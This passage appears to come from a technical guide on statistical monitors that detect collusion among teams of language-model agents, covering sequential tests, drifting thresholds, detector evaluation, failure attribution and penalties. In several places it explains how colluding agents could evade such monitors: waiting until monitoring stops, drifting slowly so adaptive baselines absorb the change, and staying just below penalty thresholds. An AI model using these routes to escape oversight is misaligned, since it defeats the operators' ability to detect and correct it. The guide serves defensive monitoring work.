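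The formula is designed for p-values, where a small number means strong evidence. It gives a multiplier of 4.45 for a p-value of 0.01, 0.64 for 0.5 and 0.52 for 0.9. If the p-values of innocent teams are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bets are fair.

A raw score doesn't work this way, even when scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first problem is that a high score means more suspicion, but the multiplier is larger for low scores. A highly suspicious team with a score of 0.9 would get a multiplier of 0.52, which counts as evidence of innocence. An innocent team that always scored 0.01 would get 4.45 every round and raise an alarm at a threshold of 100 in round four. The paper's stated condition, that the statistic's expected value is at most 1 for innocent teams, doesn't exclude raw scores, because any number between 0 and 1 meets it.

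The operator can get a p-value by comparing the score with those of innocent reference runs, as with shuffled logs. With 99 reference runs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, and an alarm takes at least four rounds. With 19 runs, the lowest is 0.05, and an alarm takes at least eight rounds.

The p-values must also be valid given the past. Whatever has happened so far, an innocent team must have at most a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01 or less in the next round, and the same must hold for every other level. Scores from the same conversation rarely meet this condition. For example, an honest agent's blunt manner may raise its team's score in every round. In the extreme case, each innocent team's p-value is the same in every round. After 20 rounds, all teams with a p-value of 0.1 or less have crossed the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is 10% instead of 1%.

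*E-valuator* (2025) describes a sequential test for single agents that accounts for this dependence. A verifier model scores the agent's work after every step. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that the evidence is the probability of the whole sequence of scores in failed runs divided by its probability in successful runs. A high score therefore adds little evidence if it usually follows another high score. The operator needs enough labelled runs of both kinds to estimate these probabilities. A second version uses a sample of runs to set a lower threshold. It raises alarms sooner, but its guarantee can fail if the sample is unrepresentative.

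The lower threshold in Rose and colleagues' recipe has a problem too. They state that stopping when the evidence falls to β limits the chance of missing collusion to β, but that would require a separate condition on how colluding teams score, which their formula doesn't ensure. With β at 0.05, five rounds with a p-value of 0.9 would end the monitoring, so a coalition could wait until round six to collude. They also describe a version for runs of fixed length that avoids this problem by using only the upper threshold. They leave testing the sequential method to future work.

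### Adaptive thresholds and slow drift

Normal behaviour changes over time, so many monitors keep updating their idea of it. There are several common methods:

- A rolling quantile sets the threshold at, for example, the 99th percentile of the latest 500 scores.
- An exponentially weighted baseline moves part of the way towards each new score, and the alarm depends on the distance between the next score and the baseline.
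- An adaptive conformal method raises the threshold after an alarm and lowers it slightly after a quiet window.

All of these methods can come to treat a failure as normal. With the rolling quantile, five windows with very high scores are enough to fill the top 1% of the record, which raises the threshold to about their level.

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, observed a similar problem in a weather forecast monitor that compared each error with those from the previous 250 steps. The squared error was usually below 1 but jumped to about 115,000 in one step. The p-value for that step was no lower than 0.011, because the monitor had already adapted to a run of unusually large errors just before it.

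An exponentially weighted baseline follows this rule:

new baseline = 0.95 × old baseline + 0.05 × new score

Suppose the average score starts to rise by 0.1 standard deviations per window, and the alarm is set at three standard deviations above the baseline. The gap between the average score and the baseline grows until both rise at the same rate. This happens when 0.05 × gap = 0.1, so the gap settles at 2 standard deviations, below the alarm threshold.

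| Windows since the rise began | Total rise | Average gap from the moving baseline | Average gap from a frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

After 100 windows, the scores have moved ten standard deviations, but the average gap is still below the alarm threshold. If the scores follow a normal distribution, random variation would push about one window in six over the threshold. The operator would see more alarms than usual, but they would not become more frequent as the behaviour got worse. A slower drift is even harder to notice. At 0.02 standard deviations per window, the gap settles at 0.4 standard deviations and only about one window in 200 raises an alarm, yet after 500 windows the scores have also moved ten standard deviations.

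Adaptive conformal methods build on work by Gibbs and Candès (2021), which Han and Qu cite. To keep alarms at 1% of windows, a monitor can raise its threshold by 0.99 units after each alarm and lower it by 0.01 after each quiet window. Ninety-nine quiet windows then lower the threshold as much as one alarm raises it, which keeps the long-run alarm rate at about 1% however the scores change, provided they stay within fixed limits. This helps an operator whose staff can review only a limited number of alarms. But if every window became bad, the monitor would still flag only about 1% of them in the long run.

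### Keeping a second, frozen baseline

The remedy is to also compare each score with a frozen baseline, which the monitor never updates. In the example, the average gap between the scores and this baseline passes three standard deviations after 30 windows. An alarm from the moving baseline alone suggests a sudden change within the usual range, while an alarm from the frozen baseline alone suggests slow drift.

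When the norm changes for a good reason, such as a rise in fuel costs, the frozen baseline keeps raising alarms until someone has established that the change is legitimate, collected new reference runs and frozen a new baseline. Until then, the operator can rely only on the moving baseline and could miss slow drift.

Sometimes the operator can instead choose a score that the legitimate change doesn't affect. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for models that predict loan defaults. The monitor takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests only which loans defaulted. A recession that doubled the odds of default on every loan would not raise an alarm, but a shift of defaults towards loans the model rated as safe could.

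A lender could take the total number of approvals as given and test how they divide between two groups of applicants. For sellers, the operator could monitor the margin over costs instead of the price. But these scores miss any failure that affects only the part they leave out. For example, a monitor that looked only at price differences between sellers would miss a cartel whose members all raised their prices by the same amount.

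### Comparisons on simulated and real streams

Farran tested how well his e-process and seven detectors from a standard software library could detect a change in a forecasting model's errors. Each of the 10,000 simulated streams had 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after it. The table shows five of the eight detectors, with delays measured in number of observations.

| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Sudden change: detected, delay | Local, expanding change: detected, delay |
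|---|---|---|---|
| Farran's e-process | 3.8% | 96.2%, 77 | 96.2%, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 27 | 99.1%, 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 60 | 52.5%, 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 405 | 22.0%, 2,050 |
| Page-Hinkley | 99.6% | 0.4%, 1 | 0.4%, 70 |

Every detector stopped at its first alarm, so a stream with an early false alarm counted as a missed change. This is why Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, appears to detect almost nothing. The three detectors not shown raised false alarms in over 90% of streams. Farran used the library's default settings for all seven detectors, so the results show why defaults need testing before use, but not how well the detectors could do after tuning.

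ADWIN, which compares older and newer data in a window of varying length, had fewer false alarms and shorter delays than the e-process. But its guarantee covers a single window, not the whole stream, so its false-alarm rate of 0.9% might not hold over a longer period. The e-process kept its false-alarm rate below its 5% limit, as the theory predicts.

Farran's method also adapts to failures, although it doesn't discard old data. It ranks each new value among all the values so far. Suppose that after 100 normal values, every new value is higher than all the normal ones. The first new value is in the top 1%, but by the hundredth, new values can fall anywhere in the top half. If the monitor doesn't detect the change soon enough, the evidence for it fades. The method also raises alarms when forecasts improve, so someone has to check the direction of the change.

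These simulated streams were stable before the change, but real ones often aren't. Han and Qu attached a monitor to software that continually corrected forecasts of electricity use, traffic, weather and other quantities. The monitor tested whether the latest forecast errors were exchangeable with earlier ones, meaning that their order carried no information. Its false-alarm limit was 5%, so it should have raised an alarm in at most about 7 of 135 runs on unaltered data, but it raised one in all 135. E-detectors applied to the same data also raised alarms in every run, even with thresholds between 1,000 and 100,000.

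Some of those alarms may have been correct, because real weather and traffic do change. Han and Qu ran two control experiments to check for false alarms. When they gave the monitor independent random scores, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, so the statistical test worked. They then ran the whole system on artificial data with no drift, and all 60 runs raised an alarm. Some part of the loop of forecasts, corrections and monitoring was therefore producing scores that broke the test's assumption.

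This second result is a serious concern for monitors of learning agents. A seller that is still learning adjusts its prices in response to earlier events, so its scores can depend on one another even when it isn't colluding. Before relying on a theoretical guarantee, an operator should run the complete monitor on runs of realistic length without collusion and count the false alarms.

The response to an alarm can also do harm. In Han and Qu's system, an alarm made the correction software adapt faster and partly reset it. During the period of large weather errors, repeated alarms kept this response active, and the error at the worst step was 12 times as large as it was without the monitor. For two of the three forecasting models, all six runs on this stream became unstable. An operator should test the automatic response to false alarms as well as the alarm itself.

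None of these comparisons used groups of agents, so how often these methods would raise false alarms on agent teams is unknown.

### Running many detectors at once

An operator with 200 teams might run a separate CUSUM for each. If each one raises a false alarm every 1,800 windows on average, the operator will get one about every nine windows, or every hour and a half with ten-minute windows.

The operator may care more about how many alarms are false than about how often false alarms occur. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms:

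FDR = expected value of (false alarms / all alarms), counted as 0 if there are no alarms

A version of this control for e-values works even if the streams depend on one another. With K streams and a target rate of α, the operator ranks the streams by e-value from highest to lowest, finds the largest k for which the kth e-value is at least K/(αk), and flags the top k streams.

Suppose there are 20 teams and the target is 10%.

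| Rank | Evidence | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 200 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 |
| 3 | 70 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 30 | 50 |

The third team is the last to meet its requirement, so the operator flags the top three. The first team falls short of the 200 it would need on its own, but the operator flags it because the other two also have strong evidence. Requiring 200 from every team would limit the chance of even one false alarm to 10%, but it would flag none of them.

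Controlling the false discovery rate on an endless stream makes detection slower. If no team is colluding, every alarm is false, so the rate is the chance of at least one alarm. The threshold has to rise over time to keep this chance below 10% forever. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that the delay can therefore be long if a change comes late. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) presents three procedures that, in numerical experiments, had shorter delays and missed fewer changes than existing methods at the same target rate. The guarantees hold only under certain conditions.

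An operator may also run several detectors on the same team. For example, a team of four has six pairs that could be colluding, and the operator could keep separate evidence for each. Rose and colleagues suggest using the lowest evidence among the candidate groups. This is safe against false alarms, but if two members collude, the evidence against the other two stays low and there may never be an alarm.

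Averaging works better. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that the average of several e-values is still a valid e-value, however much they depend on one another. The same is true of a running average across the six pairs, if the evidence for each pair is valid given everything the monitor has seen about all of them. If the other pairs contribute nothing, A and B's evidence has to reach 600 to bring the average to 100, which adds about 13 windows to the delay in our example. The operator can combine a message monitor, an activation probe and an action score in the same way, giving more weight to the one they trust most.

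## Testing a detector and confirming an alarm

A threshold can limit how often a detector raises false alarms, but the operator also needs to know how many real failures it catches. The test has five steps:

1. Collect runs with instructed failures, runs with uninstructed failures, and runs with legitimate coordination that looks similar.
2. Keep whole environments out of the training data and test the detector on them.
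3. Report recall at a false-positive rate that the operator can afford.
4. Run the detector silently on live traffic before acting on its alarms.
5. Recalibrate it whenever the agents' models, prompts or tools change.

### Collecting the test cases

Instructed failures are easy to label because the researchers know which agents they told to collude. But a detector may learn to recognise the instruction instead of the collusion, as some activation probes did. Uninstructed failures are a better guide to live use, but they are rare, and people may disagree about whether the agents colluded or just worked badly. The test also needs innocent runs that resemble collusion, such as two agents privately dividing up their work or sellers whose prices follow the same fuel costs. If all the innocent runs are easy to tell from collusion, the test will underestimate the false-positive rate.

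An operator can also create failures by altering successful runs. *ReCast* (2026) describes how Liu and colleagues built the Who&When Pro benchmark this way. They inserted one controlled error into a successful run and kept the altered run only if it failed, which gave them 12,326 failed runs with known causes. For collusion, an operator could insert a private agreement between two agents and keep the runs in which the team's result got worse.

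Every test should include a trivial detector for comparison. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that left a request unfinished without raising an error. The paper's detector measures how far an agent's activations are from those in successful runs. On airline tasks it had an AUROC of 0.78, but counting the steps in each run gave 0.77. On retail tasks the figures were 0.79 and 0.59. An operator with only the airline results would have had little reason to prefer the more complicated detector.

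### Holding out whole environments

Runs from the same environment share tools, vocabulary and patterns of behaviour. If an operator sets aside a random fifth of them for testing, the test set will contain near-copies of the training runs, and the detector's score will be too high.

*ReCast* avoids part of this problem by putting all runs of a task in either the training set (5,006 runs) or the test set (1,251 runs). This stops a detector from memorising tasks, but the same agent frameworks can still appear in both sets. An operator who expects new kinds of work should leave an entire environment out of training, for example by training on committee votes and ticket assignment and testing on code review. Activation probes that were perfect on unfamiliar committee scenarios did much worse on other kinds of work.

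A detector's performance can also depend on whom the monitored agent is talking to. Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with a local open model as the simulated customer and kept the monitored agent the same. The AUROC of a detector based on the transcript's text dropped from 0.81 to 0.55, while the activation detector's AUROC hardly changed, from 0.78 to 0.81.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose a platform runs 10,000 episodes a day, 10 of which involve collusion, and a detector catches 90% of those 10.

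| False-positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 999 | 1% |
| 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

If each alarm takes 20 minutes to review, a false-positive rate of 1% means about 36 hours of work a day. A rate of 0.1% means a little over six hours, which one person could manage. The operator can therefore work out the highest false-positive rate the reviewers have time for, then check the detector's recall at that rate. Recall is 90% throughout the table, but a stricter threshold usually lowers it. If recall fell to 50% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there would be 5 true alarms and 10 false ones, and precision would be 33%.

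Naagarajan and Streif make a similar calculation for their detector. At a false-positive rate of 10%, its precision is 25% if one run in twenty fails and 6% if one in a hundred does. They recommend using it to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review.

### What a few control runs can establish

Small tests can't confirm a low false-positive rate. If a detector's true false-positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent innocent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 14% and n = 20, that chance is about 5%, so if a detector raises no false alarms in 20 innocent runs, you can conclude only that its rate is below about 14%, at 95% confidence. On the platform above, a 14% rate would mean about 1,400 false alarms a day.

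If a detector raises no false alarms in n innocent runs, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 innocent runs without an alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Recall is also uncertain in small samples. A detector that catches 9 of 10 collusive runs has an estimated recall of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to almost 100%.

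These figures assume the runs are independent. If an operator repeats 30 scenarios 100 times each, the 3,000 runs provide good evidence about those 30 scenarios but much less about a new one.

### Silent running and recalibration

Live traffic can supply thousands of episodes with little extra work. During a silent period, the detector scores each episode and reviewers read the ones it flags, but no alarm triggers an automatic response. A reviewer who finds real harm should still stop it. Because failures are rare, the share of all episodes that the detector flags is close to its false-positive rate. If it flags 700 of the 70,000 episodes in a week, the rate is about 1%.

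Missed failures are much harder to count. In the example, the detector misses one collusive episode a day among the roughly 9,900 it doesn't flag. Reviewers who read a random 100 of those each day would find a missed case about once every three months. The operator can learn more by planting staged failures in the stream without telling the reviewers, which also tests whether they recognise a real case. Reading extra episodes that score just below the threshold can also help find missed cases.

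A threshold may no longer be valid after the agents change. Naagarajan and Streif set theirs from runs that later outcomes had confirmed as successful, and found that this reference stopped working when the agent changed and didn't transfer cleanly between domains. An operator can keep a fixed set of tasks, rerun them with every new model or prompt, and compare the scores with the old ones. If the scores have shifted, the detector should go back to running silently until there are enough new runs to set another threshold.

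### Replaying an episode

When most alarms are false, the operator needs to confirm an alarm before penalising anyone. One way is to run the episode again with a single change. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define this kind of test precisely. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ, replace agent i's action at step t with a correct one, and let the later steps follow from it to give a new run τ′. The error at step t is decisive if

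Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several errors meet this condition, they choose the earliest.

To test for collusion, the operator can replay a decision several times with a private communication channel and several times without it. Suppose a committee makes the harmful choice in 14 of 20 replays with the channel and in 5 of 20 without it. If the channel made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise only about 1% of the time. But the members might have used the channel to pass on a mistaken figure in good faith. The operator can check this by removing only the messages about how to vote.

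The operator can also replace a suspected agent with a copy that has verified instructions. This works well when every colluder is necessary. If three members of a five-member committee collude to win a majority vote, replacing any one of them defeats the plan. If four collude, replacing one doesn't change the outcome, because the other three still have a majority, so the operator also has to try replacing pairs of agents.

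A replay should use copies of the databases and simulated tools, or it might send the same payment twice. The changed run may also need information that the original tools never returned. The simulation then has to supply that information, which could influence the result.

Many failures have no single step that a replay can identify. Naagarajan and Streif searched 596 failed customer-service runs for the first database change that made the customer's goal unreachable. They could verify such a step in only 66 runs, or 11%, and in most runs the agent had given up while the goal was still possible. Across other agents and benchmarks, the share of failures with a verified step ranged from 0% to 87%. Slow drift can also be hard to trace to one step. In the earlier loan example, no single week's offers shut out the west of the town, so the operator would have to replay several weeks with the marketing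 agent's rule changed.

### Second records and innocent causes

A second kind of record can confirm an alarm or cast doubt on it. If the alarm came from messages, the operator can check the agents' actions, the tool server's log or the losses of other agents. Suppose this second check has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. On the platform with 9 true and 100 false alarms a day, about 7 true and 5 false alarms would pass both checks. Precision would rise from 8% to 59%, but overall recall would fall from 90% to 72%. The gain in precision would be smaller if both checks made the same mistakes, as two language models reading the same transcript might.

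The operator also has to consider what else could have made the agents behave alike. Suppose two purchasing agents stop buying from the same supplier on the same morning. They may have agreed to do so, or they may both have read a database that wrongly listed the supplier as bankrupt. If other agents that use the database but have no contact with the pair also stopped buying, the database is the likelier cause. The operator can then correct the entry and replay the episode. A shared instruction template or a failed tool can also make agents behave alike.

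### Finding the responsible agent and step

Reading a long log to find the cause of a failure is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. For their benchmark, Who&When, Zhang and colleagues took 184 failures from 127 teams of language-model agents and labelled each with the agent and step responsible. The labelling took three experts about 84 hours in total, and they were initially unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

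They then tested three ways of using a language model to find the cause. The model read the whole log at once, judged one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent responsible, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Judging step by step was best for finding the step where the mistake occurred, but was only 14.2% accurate, compared with about 12% for random guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

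Later tools do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and asks a language model to choose the decisive error. In one example, an agent retrieved a correct table of films, another agent overlooked one film in it, and a later step gave the wrong total. The system correctly traced the error to the agent that overlooked the film.

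The next table compares methods that all used the same 2026 model, GLM-5.2, on Who&When.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |

Older methods have also improved since 2025, so part of the progress comes from newer models, but the new method contributes a lot. It still identifies the wrong agent in more than a quarter of cases and the wrong step in almost half, so an operator should treat its answer as a suggestion of where to look first.

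On 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, DeFA found the right step 80.3% of the time, and the simple method of reading the whole log at once found it 69.7% of the time. On failures that arose naturally, the same simple method was right only 17.9% of the time. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that inserted errors can be much easier to find than natural ones, so a test built only from inserted failures could overstate any tool's accuracy.

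A detector can also score high accuracy because of how people labelled the runs. In most of the customer-service runs studied by Naagarajan and Streif, the labelled step was the one where the agent gave up, usually the last. On one set of retail tasks, a rule that always named the last step was right 96% of the time, while their activation-based tool was right 12% of the time. On Who&When, the best rule of this kind is right only 12% to 16% of the time, so DeFA's result there reflects more than the position of the labelled step.

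Some failures have more than one reasonable explanation. Naagarajan and Streif note that in another benchmark, TRAIL, 81% of 143 runs contained more than one labelled error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces an expert-labelled benchmark that allows for this ambiguity, and raises doubts about fully automated labels.

These benchmarks mostly contain honest teams that failed through mistakes, and the usual score gives credit for naming one agent, although collusion involves at least two. If correcting either of two colluders would have prevented the failure, the rule of choosing the earliest error assigns all the blame to whichever acted first. Solomon and colleagues did test deliberate attacks from outside the team. Their cause-finding agent traced these better than language-model judges did, but it was slightly worse at tracing hallucinations and bias.

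The tools may be more useful for finding patterns across many failures. All three original methods correctly identified which agent in a five-agent team caused the most failures, though they were often wrong about individual cases. An operator could use the number of failures attributed to each agent to decide which agent's instructions to examine first.

### Tracing group outcomes to individual behaviour

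A single agent rarely causes polarisation or similar outcomes, so the operator needs to know which habits or rules produce them. *CAMO* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for these causes in simulations of language-model agents.

The system first has language models read background texts and propose factors that it can calculate from the simulation's logs, such as ratios, rolling statistics and measures of the network. It keeps a factor Z only if knowing it reduces the uncertainty about the outcome Y by more than a set amount, given the factors V that it has already kept:

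H(Y | V) − H(Y | V, Z) > threshold

Here H measures uncertainty. The system then removes any factor that the others make redundant. The remaining factors form an estimate of the Markov boundary, the smallest set of factors that carries all the available information about the outcome.

A factor that predicts polarisation may be a result of it rather than a cause. To find the direction of an uncertain link, the system runs pairs of simulations that differ only in one factor's value, with the other sources of randomness held fixed. If changing the factor consistently changes the outcome, the system treats the factor as a cause. It then traces the causes back to the agents' basic behaviour or the simulation's settings.

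Yu and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery platform whose causal structure they knew. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as its language model, the system found both factors in the Markov boundary and every causal link between the logged variables, but added one false link. With other models, it added between two and nine. Removing the paired simulations from the GPT-5 mini version raised the number of errors in the inferred causal structure from 5 to 10.

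They also tried it on a simulated society in which opinions polarised and nobody knew the true causes. On average, three of its five top-ranked causes were effective points for intervention, compared with 2.5 for the best alternative method. For the spread of inflammatory messages, the figures were 3 and 1.3. These averages come from only three runs.

The method can miss causes that leave no trace in the logs, and its results apply only to the simulation. To use it on a live team, an operator would first need a simulation that behaves like that team, and would then have to test the proposed remedy on the team itself.

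### What happens when alarms have consequences

Few studies connect a collusion detector to penalties and measure the result. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) did so in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms run by language models each made two products. The market follows earlier work by Lin and colleagues, in which such firms divided the market by each making mostly a different product.

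The study compared three conditions, each with 90 runs across six combinations of models. The first had no rules, and in the second the firms' instructions included a ban on collusion. In the third, a program checked the public market data every round for simultaneous changes in output, unusually steady output, high concentration and high specialisation. If it found signs of collusion, the firm got a warning, then a fine, and finally a suspension.

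The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the level expected under competition.

| Result | No rules | Written ban | Detector and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (score of 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The average score fell in all six combinations of models. The researchers fixed the thresholds and penalties before collecting these runs, so they didn't tune the detector on its final test data.

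The better scores may still overstate the benefit to buyers, because the researchers measured success by specialisation and concentration, the same two quantities the detector penalised. Firms could therefore lower their scores by spreading output over both products without competing harder. Profits fell by 16% compared with no rules, but the fines may account for some of that drop.

The study doesn't give a false-alarm rate. At least one firm received a warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs, but there was no control condition with firms known to be competing. Firms can specialise to some extent without colluding, because each makes more of whatever it can produce cheaply. The researchers chose thresholds that they expected to raise few false alarms, but only a control with competing firms could confirm this.

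The cost of a wrong alarm depends on how far the penalties have escalated. A first warning costs nothing, but fines rise from 35% to 75% and then 100% of the firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A firm earning $1,600 a round would lose $560 at the lowest rate and all $1,600 at the highest. If the firm were wrongly suspended for five rounds, it would lose $8,000. Buyers would suffer too, because removing one of two firms leaves the other with a monopoly. The system suspended firms only 12 times and blocked 244 other suspensions because the signs of collusion had not lasted long enough.

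False alarms also weaken the deterrent. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that penalties deter collusion if

pS ≥ extra profit from collusion

where p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty and S is the penalty's expected size. If collusion earns an extra $300 a round and p is 50%, a penalty of $600 is enough. But suppose an honest firm has a 30% chance of the same penalty. Colluding then raises the chance of a penalty by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty has to be $1,500. Idowu and colleagues warn of a further cost, that agents facing aggressive penalties may avoid legitimate cooperation as well.

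### How acting on alarms changes later data

Once alarms have consequences, the detector influences the data that its operator later uses to retrain it. Suppose five episodes a day involve private agreements and five involve tacit price matching. The detector flags all five agreements but only one case of price matching, and reviewers read only flagged episodes. After 30 days, the records contain 180 confirmed cases of collusion and 120 cases of price matching that count as innocent because nobody reviewed them. A detector trained on these records would learn to ignore price matching.

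Stopping a run also cuts its record short. If the operator stops every flagged run in the third round, most confirmed cases of collusion will be three rounds long, and a new detector trained on these records could learn to flag short runs. To prevent this, the operator can train the detector on only the first three rounds of every run.

The threshold can drift too. Suppose the operator sets it so that 1% of innocent runs raise an alarm, then recalibrates on new runs but leaves out the flagged ones. The remaining scores are lower, so the new threshold is lower. After ten such recalibrations, the false-positive rate would be about 10%. The operator can prevent this by putting the runs that reviewers have cleared back into the reference set.

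A learning agent that is penalised whenever its score crosses a threshold may learn to stay just below it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list this kind of gaming among the limits of their system. Penalties that work also lower the detector's precision, because they make failures rarer. For example, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have 95% precision if half of all runs involved severe collusion, as in the market without rules. If the share fell to 5.6%, as it did with penalties, precision would be 52%.

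The best protection is to keep reviewing a random sample of episodes that raised no alarm. If reviewers read 1% of these episodes, each reviewed episode can count as 100 in the new training data. In the price-matching example, this would find only about one of the 120 cases missed each month, so it would correct the training data slowly. The operator should also keep a fixed test set that no intervention has affected, and record the score, threshold and response for every episode. Naagarajan and Streif recommend including all alerts in the audit trail, because someone could also use an easy-to-run monitor to find failed runs and quietly delete them.
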